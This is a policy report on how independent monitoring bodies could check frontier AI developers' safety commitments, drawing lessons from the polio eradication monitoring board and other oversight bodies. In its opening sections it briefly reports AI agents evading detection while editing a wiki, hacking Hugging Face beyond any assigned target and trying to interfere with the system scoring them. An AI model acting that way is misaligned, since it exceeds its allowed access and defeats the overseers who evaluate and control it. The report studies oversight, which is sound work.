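# Independent monitoring bodies for AI developers' commitments: design and powers

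## What an independent monitoring body does, and what AI developers have promised

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have publicly promised to test models before release, let outsiders probe them, and hold a model back if they cannot contain its dangers. Most of the evidence on whether they keep these promises is inside the companies, in training records, internal test results and staff conversations. Outsiders see what the companies choose to publish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that his company's safety documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) immediately picked out this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His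 Models*.

A company may omit important information. OpenAI did not disclose an episode in which its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips there on evading detection. Researchers later uncovered it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. A safety test that a developer promised and then skipped is harder to discover because, unlike wiki edits, it leaves no traces for outsiders to find.

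### Verifying, reporting and triggering a consequence

An independent monitoring body exists to close this gap. It is any outside organisation or board that checks whether another organisation kept its promises and reports the result. Its work has three parts.

Monitors must verify whether an organisation has met its commitments, which are its public promises to do or not do something. Verification requires evidence that the monitors can test for themselves, so reading the company's own summary does not count. One way to get better evidence is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents.

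Monitoring bodies must also report their findings to someone other than the managers whose conduct is in question, usually including the public. How much a published report reveals depends largely on redaction, the removal of information before publication. A company can have good or bad reasons for redacting a passage. Good reasons include protecting a customer's data and withholding details that would help an attacker.

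The consequence of a finding is the easiest part of a monitoring body's design to leave out. At its weakest, the body issues advisory findings, which the monitored organisation may lawfully ignore. A duty to respond is stronger: the organisation must answer each recommendation publicly by a set date. Escalation takes an unresolved concern to a higher authority, such as the company's board or a regulator. An enforcement power goes furthest, because the monitors can impose a consequence for a broken commitment or have a court or regulator impose it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She included among those tools a mandatory duty to fix what the testers find.

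Some monitoring bodies are boards with appointed members and a standing mandate, like the one that has monitored the polio eradication programme. A board repeatedly reviews the same promises, whether or not the timing is convenient for the organisation that made them.

### Neighbouring institutions

Four other kinds of institution do work that looks similar, and people often speak of them as if they were interchangeable.

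An evaluator tests AI models or examines a developer's practices, usually under a contract with the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. It assessed OpenAI's Astra model before release and had four business days to do so, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The disclosure standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but checking whether the developer then applied the safeguards it had promised for a dangerous model takes different evidence, such as decisions, dates, access logs and the accounts of the people involved.

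A financial-style auditor checks a company's statements or controls against a published standard and signs an opinion. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited services of this kind for AI. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), who has a commercial interest in the subject, has criticised in *Schellman CEO* what she regards as a large loophole in the White House's agreement with AI companies. No standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so an auditor and its client have to agree on what the opinion will cover.

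A regulator gets its powers from statute. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules. But a regulator's job is to enforce the law, which doesn't require most of what frontier developers have promised.

A company's own safety committee can see more than any of these. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, drawn from its directors, can delay a model's release. But its members are part of the organisation that made the promises, and they decide how much of what they learn to disclose.

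One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. When Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments" as well as test models, and such verification is monitoring. Accenture is still not a board, because it works under an agreement with the developer it examines and has no mandate from anyone else.

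### The promises, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more companies joined that September. They promised to carry out internal and external security testing before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments were loosely worded and not legally binding. A company that commissioned a single limited outside test could claim to have kept the promise on external testing, and a monitor would have had trouble proving otherwise.

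In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were a wider group than the signatories of the 2023 American commitments and included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This promise was much stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, but it was still voluntary. Outside monitoring was optional, as the companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing whether they followed their own frameworks.

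A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These are the most specific promises on the list, and a monitoring body would spend most of its time on them. Their weakness is that the developer can rewrite them alone, which is less true of both sets of joint commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, charges that version 3 of its policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list that includes this charge, along with Amodei's reply, which listed costly choices Anthropic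 had made in the other direction.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face civil penalties. This gives developers a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. One complaint on Calvin's list is that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If he is right, a monitor who checks only the statutory document will miss some of the most important promises.

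**Pledges to admit outside evaluators, 12 September 2026**

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had attacked systems nobody had told them to target and had tried to interfere with the system scoring them. Amodei cited the incident, and the growing use of AI to build more capable AI, as reasons to slow down and admit outside evaluators. A developer that had lost control of its agents was poorly placed to ask the public to trust what it said about its internal practices.

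Amodei promised in his essay that independent evaluators would work permanently inside Anthropic, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control, though he reserved the right to make some redactions. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, their tasks would include assessing whether the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and examining models during training. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied on X that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too. Neither pledge is legally binding. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the step "voluntarily and unilaterally".

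Altman's pledge has already produced the kind of dispute a monitoring body would settle. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Several AI safety researchers told a reporter that the arrangement fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a different and weaker promise, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The critics seem to be right about the wording, but they are researchers and a blogger, and OpenAI has no obligation to answer them.

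On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after the pledges, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both their companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

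The signatories agreed to four layers of control, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). First, each company will use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend), and will ensure that the models do not hack into systems. Second, it will empower an internal team to check that the controls work. Third, it will engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check this as well. Fourth, it will designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems they reveal.

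The Accord provides for a good deal of verification but little of a monitoring body's other two tasks. The external auditor's report goes to the company's own directors, and none of the four clauses requires anyone to publish it. The only consequence they set for a bad finding is that the company should correct the fault.

The Accord is also not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework. The text leaves open the possibility that legislators might one day codify its terms. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord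 on Thursday* (2026) reported. By the January date they will also "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord, which means that each company's own committee will judge whether it has complied.

### Who monitors these promises now

As of early December 2026, no standing board monitors the commitments of frontier developers. Evaluators do the existing monitoring under agreements with the companies they examine. Anthropic's evaluators are Accenture, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and began work inside the company in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement, for example, gives a team of six people four months.

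Readers could mistake several other existing or possible bodies for a board. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It belongs to the administration that brokered the Accord, and on that timetable it will finish by mid-February 2027. Trump has also said that he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but when he raised the idea he named no members and did not explain how it would operate. The Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and each company finds its own.

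In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would test models before deployment but would not check most of the promises above. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. This would make the September pledges a legal duty, though from what its backers have said, the bill covers evaluators and not a board.

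The technology industry has one well-known standing board, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. It has no authority over AI safety commitments, but board member Nossel (2026) draws on experience there in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to consider what oversight of frontier AI would need. The closest in form to a monitoring body for those commitments is perhaps the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that periodically convenes a panel of experts to grade developers. The panel relies on published documents and what the companies choose to tell it. It reports bluntly but cannot inspect the companies to verify that information.

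## What polio eradication shows about money, monitoring and results

Polio is a viral disease that mostly strikes young children and can paralyse or kill them. It has no cure, but vaccines prevent it. In 1988 the World Health Assembly, where governments set World Health Organization (WHO) policy, resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that took on the task, missed that deadline and later ones. Since the end of 2010 a standing board of outside experts has reviewed the GPEI's progress and published its findings. Rutter and Donaldson (2014), in *Oversight role of the Independent Monitoring Board of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, knew of no earlier equivalent in any global health programme. Donaldson chairs the board, so this is an insider's account.

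In some ways polio is an easy case for a monitor. The promise to eradicate it is simple, because wild poliovirus is either still infecting people or gone, and laboratories can trace a strain's origin. Promises to keep an AI model's risks at a tolerable level are much harder to judge. A board that struggles to get results from the polio programme would probably struggle more with a frontier developer.

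Six agencies run the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI): WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Gates Foundation and Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries. According to GPEI's *Polio Oversight Board (POB) Terms of Reference* (2024), leaders of these agencies and donor representatives sit on the Polio Oversight Board, which sets strategy and approves resources. Despite its name, this board governs the programme, and a separate group, the Independent Monitoring Board, monitors it.

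### How the board works

By 2010 many of the programme's supporters were unhappy with its lack of progress and wanted to know more about how it operated. In a 2015 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Bristol and Millard found that the GPEI created the board under pressure from these supporters. They interviewed 23 people, including board members and officials from donors, partner agencies and affected countries, according to the summary in The Communication Initiative's *The Power of Straight Talk*. The World Health Assembly had also asked for a monitor. The board first met in Geneva on 21 and 22 December 2010. Campbell reported that week for SciDev.Net that health officials hoped to treat the last case of polio by December 2013, but that the programme was $810 million short of funding.

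The Independent Monitoring Board had eight members in 2015 and four in 2025. Its 24th report, *The Glass Mountain* (2025), lists the four as Sir Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer of England; Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC; Ala Alwan, a former WHO regional director; and Susan Goldstein, a South African professor of public health. Frieden and Alwan had held senior posts in agencies that run the programme. The board's *List of Participants* (2016) shows that its members in May 2014 included a serving official, Egypt's assistant minister of health. People with such careers know where a health programme is likely to hide its problems. They may also find it harder to criticise former colleagues, although the board's reports show little sign of this.

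The Independent Monitoring Board lists its members on its website but does not explain who appoints them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the polio programme could drop a member whose conclusions it disliked.

The GPEI has been more open about a second monitor, the Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board, which it created in 2016. Polio money pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in many poor countries, and the board checks whether governments and other health programmes are ready to take them over. Its members serve in a personal capacity, according to GPEI's *Transition Independent Monitoring Board*, and receive expenses but no pay, according to GPEI's *Transition IMB*. The programme's governing body requested the board, gave it an initial term of three years and receives its reports. Donaldson chairs this board too.

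In 2014 the Independent Monitoring Board met senior programme officials every three to six months and published a report about three weeks after each meeting. It now publishes one report a year. Its July 2025 meeting involved more than 30 hours of discussion with almost 100 people, and the report followed in September. The longer interval matters because polio can return quickly. Most of the areas of Pakistan that seemed clear of the virus in mid-2023 had it again during 2024, so an annual report came too late to help stop the early spread.

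The board does its own analysis of case counts, virus sample results, standard performance indicators and other programme data, much of which comes from the GPEI. When progress towards a milestone falls short, the board labels the milestone "at risk", "off track" or "missed". It then advises countries, agencies or donors on how to correct course, and later evaluates whether they carried out their plans and whether the plans worked. Because the set of labels is fixed, readers can compare verdicts from year to year and check afterwards whether the board was right.

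The board does not show drafts to the programme. It sends finished reports to the heads of the partner agencies before publishing them, so the agencies can prepare a reply but cannot negotiate the wording. The board acknowledges that it will sometimes make small factual errors in condensing so much material, and it offers to correct the online version when someone points them out. It also runs its own website. These are strong protections for a board that the monitored organisation set up.

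The board can publish its findings, but otherwise it can only advise. Unlike boards in some other fields, it cannot block a decision or impose a penalty. Nor can it withhold money, dismiss a manager or require a government to take part. Afghanistan's health minister and his polio officials did not travel to the July 2025 meeting, although the arrangements were in place, so the board had to question the country's polio director online.

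### Money that arrived whatever the results

The table gives the number of wild polio cases and the state of funding for three of the programme's target dates. The last column describes funding around each date rather than a running total, because the best-known spending figure, about $22 billion, is a total for 37 years.

| Target date | Goal | Wild polio cases | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Treat the last case | 416 in 2013 | $810 million short in December 2010 |
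| End of 2023 | Stop transmission of wild and vaccine-derived virus | 12 in 2023, then 99 in 2024 | About $300 million a year for the endemic countries |
| 2029 | Eradicate polio, under a strategy first meant to end in 2026 | 28 by 3 September 2025 | About $22 billion spent since 1988; $6.9 billion budgeted for 2022–2029 |

The $22 billion figure comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's account of the board's 24th report. The money bought a great deal of progress. Polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 children in 1988, and by 2025 wild poliovirus was endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. But years of spending on the last part of the task have not produced a lasting result.

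The Independent Monitoring Board blamed this partly on the way donors pay. Funding for the endemic countries had stayed at around $300 million a year for at least five to ten years, whether results improved or got worse. One participant in the board's discussions called this the "curse of affluence". In Afghanistan the money kept coming however badly the authorities ran the programme, and some people there regarded polio as "an economy". A government that depends on eradication funds has a reason not to eradicate the disease. The steady payments are documented, but the board relied on what people told it about Afghan motives.

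Outside the endemic countries, lack of money was sometimes a constraint. The African programme did not have enough funds, vaccine or staff to respond to every outbreak, so from 2022 it concentrated on some places and accepted a higher risk of polio in others. Its staff knew that some children would be paralysed as a result. In many countries, money that donors had already committed reached vaccination teams late. Money can therefore help, but steady funding with no consequence for poor performance did not secure eradication in the countries where eradication mattered most.

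The donors had independent assessments throughout this period. The board wrote that they kept paying because health ministers would ask for general assurances about oversight and seldom questioned whether funding should continue. Officials in donor governments complained that the programme's own reports were too technical and contained too little about individual countries. Ministers had become sceptical by 2025, but the programme's budget fell from about $1 billion a year to $750 million largely because the United States was withdrawing from global health. The monitors' verdicts had little to do with the cut.

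The board's remedy was to tie funding to performance. This is difficult because cutting the budget of a failing vaccination programme can leave the most exposed children with even less protection. Afghanistan already had a results-based financing scheme, and the country's polio director told the board that it had produced nothing tangible. A workable penalty would have to fall on the managers responsible without interrupting vaccination.

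### Checking the vaccination figures

After giving a child polio drops, a vaccinator marks the child's finger with ink so that supervisors and surveyors can see whom the team has reached. In July 2025 Nigeria's polio team told the Independent Monitoring Board that studies had found 13% of children during campaigns had been marked without being given the vaccine. The reasons included poor training and vaccinators' fear of reporting low coverage. The programme dismissed a third of the teams it had identified as problematic.

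Nigeria's campaigns had nevertheless been passing about 90% of their sample surveys. Surveyors usually count a child as vaccinated if they see the ink, so a false mark can mislead them as well as the supervisor. A second check adds little when it relies on the same evidence as the first. A log entry for a developer's safety test has the same weakness if the team under review wrote it.

Sewage samples are harder to fake. Infected people shed poliovirus in their faeces, so laboratories can detect it in wastewater even when nobody has developed paralysis. In 2025, samples showed intense circulation in Lahore, a city with no reported cases. Virus that Israeli laboratories found in wastewater was traced to Zamfara, a state in northern Nigeria. Reviews of old medical cases also exposed gaps in surveillance. In three Nigerian states, investigators re-examined 1,196 suspected cases of sudden limb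 weakness, a symptom that should prompt a polio test, and confirmed 580 that had been missed.

Most of these checks belong to the programme or its partners, and Nigeria's own team disclosed the false marks. The evidence was valuable because it did not come from the vaccinators being checked. The board contributed by collecting this evidence and publishing it alongside the official account.

The board also changed what people counted. *Every Missed Child* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012) says the board's June 2012 report concentrated on 2.7 million children in six countries who had never received a dose. A campaign can report high average coverage while missing the same families every time, and those families are enough to keep the virus circulating. In southern Afghanistan, even average coverage is difficult to calculate because teams cannot go from house to house and do not know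 how many children are inside. The board put coverage there at 70–80% at most.

One of the board's statistics is less persuasive. It compared successive vaccination rounds in Pakistan and found that 44% over the past ten years had lower coverage than the round before, rising to 48% in the most recent 18 months. The board presented this as evidence that the programme could not maintain its quality. However, about half of all rounds would be worse than their predecessors if coverage moved up and down around a constant level. The figures suggest that Pakistan was not improving steadily, but they do not show a decline. Monitors who publish their own analysis therefore need someone else to check it.

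### Pakistan's apparent success, 2021–23

Between 2021 and 2023 wild poliovirus almost disappeared from Pakistan and Afghanistan. The few remaining chains of infection were mostly in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province in north-western Pakistan, and in eastern Afghanistan. Many people in the programme believed that better management had finally worked, and Pakistan's government claimed to have interrupted transmission.

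Two experts, Natalia Molodecky and Roland Sutter, later examined the programme's data up to May 2025 and proposed a different explanation, which the Independent Monitoring Board adopted in its 24th report. They found that immunity to polio had been falling while cases were disappearing. The pandemic had interrupted vaccination campaigns, and the programme had diverted effort to outbreaks of type 2 poliovirus, using vaccines that protected less well against the wild virus. Immunity to the wild virus dropped below 90% in both countries. Immunity to type 2 dropped below 80%, yet that virus also stopped circulating.

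The experts concluded that Covid restrictions were a more likely cause of the improvement than better vaccination, which should have raised immunity. Poliovirus in the region travels with people along established routes, particularly to and from Karachi, and the restrictions interrupted that travel. Mathematical models also showed the virus spreading less easily during the pandemic. Immunity had peaked in 2019, so the restrictions came at a favourable time. Once normal movement resumed, the virus returned to Karachi, Peshawar and Quetta, and the two countries recorded 99 cases in 2024.

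This explanation fits the evidence better than the government's, but it is still inferred from timing and models. The strictest lockdowns came in 2020 and cases stayed low into 2023, so the argument depends on the virus taking a long time to rebuild. In its chapter on the endemic countries, the board wrote that the pandemic's effects "may have been the primary driver", but in its conclusions it treated the restrictions as the established cause.

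The board had itself been partly misled. In September 2023 it judged the goal of stopping wild poliovirus by the end of the year "off track", and the programme missed the deadline. But the board also praised Pakistan's progress in keeping the virus out of its old strongholds. The programme had stopped classifying those areas as endemic so that it could concentrate on southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. It assured the board that it could quickly stop any new infections elsewhere. In 2024 the board warned against concentrating on a few areas, and it later called the reclassification a mistake.

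For a while, polio case numbers fell even as the programme's work deteriorated. A monitor that followed only these numbers would have given the programme a good report. A monitor could make the same mistake with an AI developer that goes a year without a serious incident, because the lack of incidents may be due more to luck or limited use than to safeguards.

### What happened to the recommendations

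After meeting in London in late October 2012, the board called for travellers from Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan to be vaccinated or have their vaccination checked before departure. It asked the expert committee that advises WHO under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the international spread of disease, for a standing recommendation to this effect by May 2013, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Polio's Last Stand* (2012).

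By the end of May 2013, WHO had not recommended vaccination for travellers. It did so in May 2014, when Margaret Chan, then its director-general, declared the spread of polio an international emergency. By then the virus had crossed several borders. The strictest measures applied to Pakistan, Syria and Cameroon, only one of which was on the board's original list.

Bristol and Millard treat the 2014 measures as an example of the board's influence, and they may be right that the board had made them more likely. But new outbreaks gave WHO a strong reason to act whatever the board had said. The board could propose the measure and set a date, but WHO had the legal authority to recommend it to governments, and it acted a year after that date.

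The board succeeded more quickly when it recommended that the World Health Assembly treat polio eradication as an emergency. WHO's vaccine advisers supported the idea, and the Assembly declared a programme emergency in a resolution in May 2012. Nigeria and Pakistan then set up emergency operations centres to coordinate their campaigns. The CDC credited the change with "substantial progress", though as one of the programme's partners it was judging its own work.

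Many other recommendations have been harder to track. In 2025, Nigeria's team told the Independent Monitoring Board that, by its own assessment, it had implemented nine (64%) of the recommendations in the previous year's report. The board complained that the programme had been slow to adopt even a minor proposal to report injected-vaccine coverage in its weekly bulletin. It concluded that 14 years of urging countries to improve had achieved only limited results, and addressed most of its 2025 recommendations to the global programme instead.

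The GPEI generally replies politely. It publicly welcomed the 23rd and 24th reports, and in response to the 24th it agreed that lower donor support would cause difficulties. Readers cannot learn from a welcome which recommendations the programme accepts, who will carry them out or by when. Bristol and Millard called in 2015 for a clearer way to assess whether the programme was responding to criticism. Presern and Phillips (2025) were still asking for one in *Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) Governance Review*.

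Their external review, based on 38 interviews and observation of meetings, strongly supported keeping the board and merging it with the transition board. They wanted the governing body to publish a formal, timely response to every report and to explain any recommendation it considered unworkable, which would amount to a duty to respond. They noted that several of their proposals repeated those of a 2020 review, so the governing body had been slow to act on its own reviewers' advice as well as the board's.

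Presern and Phillips also found that people in the programme wanted more specific recommendations, each with a clear owner. Ideally the board would also give each one a deadline and a measure of success. Two of the 22 recommendations in the board's 2025 report show why. One is to "add more dynamism" to the way health services work together after an outbreak, which nobody could prove they had done. The other sets four time limits for handling an outbreak. The first allows seven days from the onset of illness to a report, and the last requires vaccination to start within 14 days of laboratory identification. A country that misses any of the four has not met the recommendation for that outbreak, and its government would find that hard to dispute even if it disagreed with the limits.

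The Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board has had similar trouble. Its 2025 report, *The lost art of future-proofing*, reviews WHO's response to the eight recommendations in the board's previous report and describes a pattern of "partial engagement". The board had asked WHO to merge two planning processes, and WHO answered that it was linking them closely. The board had also asked for an emergency effort to increase coverage with the injected vaccine, and WHO pointed to existing activities. Seven countries reported that they had completed transition plans, but several plans dated from 2021, and the board suspected that countries were writing them mainly to comply with a requirement. The board published its recommendations beside WHO's answers, which at least let readers see where WHO had been evasive.

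Some proposals are adopted quickly. The first recommendation in the 24th report was to make a committee of health ministers from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region responsible for stopping wild polio in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The governing body adopted this change in September 2025, according to Dawn. The change suited WHO's regional leadership, which was already committed to the work, and did not require any donor to withhold money.

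### The withdrawal of type 2 vaccine in 2016

The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus. Where too few children are immune, it can spread from person to person and gradually regain the ability to paralyse. By 2016 wild type 2 poliovirus had been extinct for years, so the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing disease without preventing any. That April, countries switched together to an oral vaccine without the type 2 virus.

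The risk was that some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating and would reach a growing number of children with no immunity. To contain this risk, the programme needed wide use of the injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot cause outbreaks, and a fast response wherever type 2 appeared. The board had raised concerns about both before the switch. Bristol and Millard's list of its interventions up to 2015 includes its call to settle a long-running dispute over when to introduce the injected vaccine, and its criticism of the programme's weakness in anticipating and handling outbreaks. The board's eleventh report came out in May 2015, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 23 May 2015] IMB Eleventh Report* (2015), less than a year before the withdrawal. But Bristol and Millard's list contains no advice to postpone the switch.

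In the outbreaks that followed, countries reported more than 400 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio in 2024, 36% of them in Nigeria. Polio of all kinds paralysed 463 children outside the endemic countries that year, compared with 99 inside them. Nigeria had used more than 450 million doses of a newer, more stable type 2 vaccine since 2021 but still had not stopped transmission by 2025, partly because each dose protected only about 12% of the children who received it.

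The programme made the switch on schedule, as it had committed to do. A board that only compares actions with promises would have recorded this as a success. To prevent the harm, someone had to ask whether the switch was still wise and whether the conditions for it were in place. Monitors can do this only if their mandate allows them to question a commitment as well as check whether it was kept.

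### Whether the board made a difference

Rutter and Donaldson argued that independence allowed the board to raise difficult issues that others could not. Bristol and Millard's interviewees largely agreed, and credited the board's blunt reports with making managers act more urgently. Both accounts depend on people involved in the programme. They are good evidence that officials paid attention to the board, but much weaker evidence that it reduced polio cases.

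Comparing countries is a better test of the board's effect. India is often cited as the programme's best example of success, and in a speech published in November 2012, WHO's director-general endorsed the board's description of India's achievement as "magnificent" (WHO, 2012). But India's last case of wild polio occurred in January 2011, a few weeks after the board first met, so the board could not have caused a success that was almost complete when it began.

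Nigeria is a more interesting case because the board was active throughout. The country stopped wild polio with a programme that combined technical skill with the trust of local communities, and which one of the board's sources called "a thing of beauty". After Africa was certified free of wild polio in 2020, WHO's African office let hundreds of experienced staff go. The board repeatedly urged Nigeria to prepare for a return of polio, but the country did not, and it became the main source of vaccine-derived virus in Africa. The same board monitored Nigeria during both the success and the relapse, but the quality of the programme had changed.

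Pakistan received similar scrutiny and set up similar emergency centres, but has never stopped wild polio. Conflict explains only part of this. Of the 45.4 million children its campaigns aim to reach, about 1.2 million face direct security constraints, and the Independent Monitoring Board found that poor campaign work accounts for more than half of all missed children. The virus persists in Lahore, even though the city is accessible and has relatively good routine vaccination. In southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, by contrast, insecurity and community boycotts keep vaccinators from more than 100,000 children. That area had six of Pakistan's seven cases in the latest quarter the board reviewed in 2025.

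Afghanistan allows a closer comparison because its eastern and southern regions share a national government, donors and monitors. In the east, local officials and elders have worked with vaccinators, who divide the area into clusters of two or three houses and keep logbooks of missed children. In the south, the authorities refuse house-to-house visits and largely exclude women from the teams. The eastern programme has made measurable progress, while the board saw no viable plan for stopping transmission in the south. The east has relatively few sewage-testing sites, so some of its apparent improvement could be due to missed infections. Access still explains the contrast better than money or monitoring, which the regions shared.

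Conflict does not make failure certain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo appears to have reduced transmission despite fighting in the east, though gaps in surveillance may be hiding cases there too. The country records suggest that political access limits what a vaccination programme can achieve, and that management determines how close it comes to that limit. A monitor can put pressure on managers, but it has much less influence over an armed group or a government that does not attend its meetings.

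The board's effect is hard to isolate because no second eradication programme fought the same virus over the same years without a board. Comparing the periods before and after 2010, when the board was created, does not solve this problem. Annual cases had already fallen from an estimated 350,000 to fewer than 2,000 by then, and the places that remained were the most difficult. The slow progress since is therefore not evidence that monitoring failed, nor is the further decline in cases evidence that it worked, since vaccination campaigns continued throughout.

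The board's record is a better guide to whether its judgements were accurate. In 2023 it correctly predicted that the programme would miss its deadline, although this was a fairly safe prediction because the programme had missed so many before. Its warnings about Nigeria were more impressive, because they identified a particular weakness while the country was celebrating. But in 2023 it also praised gains in Pakistan that disappeared within a year. Overall, the board's record makes it worth listening to, but its accuracy did not ensure that anyone acted on its advice.

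Bristol and Millard thought other programmes could benefit from a similar board if it had strong leadership, clear milestones and the willingness to criticise openly, and if the programme it monitored was open to criticism. A board's founders can provide for most of this through its design and appointments, but they cannot guarantee that the organisation under review will be open. In 2025, Pakistan's officials discussed their problems with what the board called unprecedented candour, while health workers in Afghanistan were increasingly afraid to speak. An advisory board could do little in Afghanistan because it could neither protect the people who knew what was wrong nor compel the authorities to answer.

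## What happened when boards' findings were advisory, binding or overruled

The polio board could publish its findings but could not make anyone act on them. Four other monitoring bodies have had more power, and each relies mainly on a different kind. The World Bank Group's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman investigates broken promises, but the directors of the organisation it monitors decide what to do about its findings. Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company, but only on individual posts. The Bangladesh Accord turned clothing brands' safety promises into a contract that trade unions could enforce. The UK government must by law respond to the Climate Change Committee's advice, and judges have twice ruled the government's climate plans unlawful.

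### The World Bank's ombudsman and the Cambodian loans

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, invests in private companies in developing countries. Its Sustainability Framework commits it to managing the environmental and social risks of what it finances. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), established in 1999, hears complaints from people who believe that one of these investments has harmed them. It can mediate between the complainants and the company, or investigate whether IFC followed its own policies. CAO is an office under a director general rather than a board, but it has a standing mandate. It handled 63 cases in its 2025 financial year and closed 18 of them, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

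The office has strong protections on paper. IFC and MIGA, a sister agency that insures investments, adopted a policy under which the director general reports to IFC's directors, who represent its member governments, and not to its managers (IFC/MIGA, 2021). The directors can remove the director general only for cause and have no editorial input into investigation reports. A former director general can never work for the World Bank Group again, so a serving one has no reason to please a future employer there.

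CAO has much less control over what follows a finding. IFC's managers propose an action plan, and CAO publishes its investigation only after the directors approve the plan, so the directors can delay publication by delaying approval. They held back a highly critical report on a rubber company in Liberia for more than a year, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). CAO then checks whether IFC carries out the plan, but it is not allowed to follow up any finding for which the plan contains no action, so managers can keep an awkward finding from being monitored by proposing no action on it.

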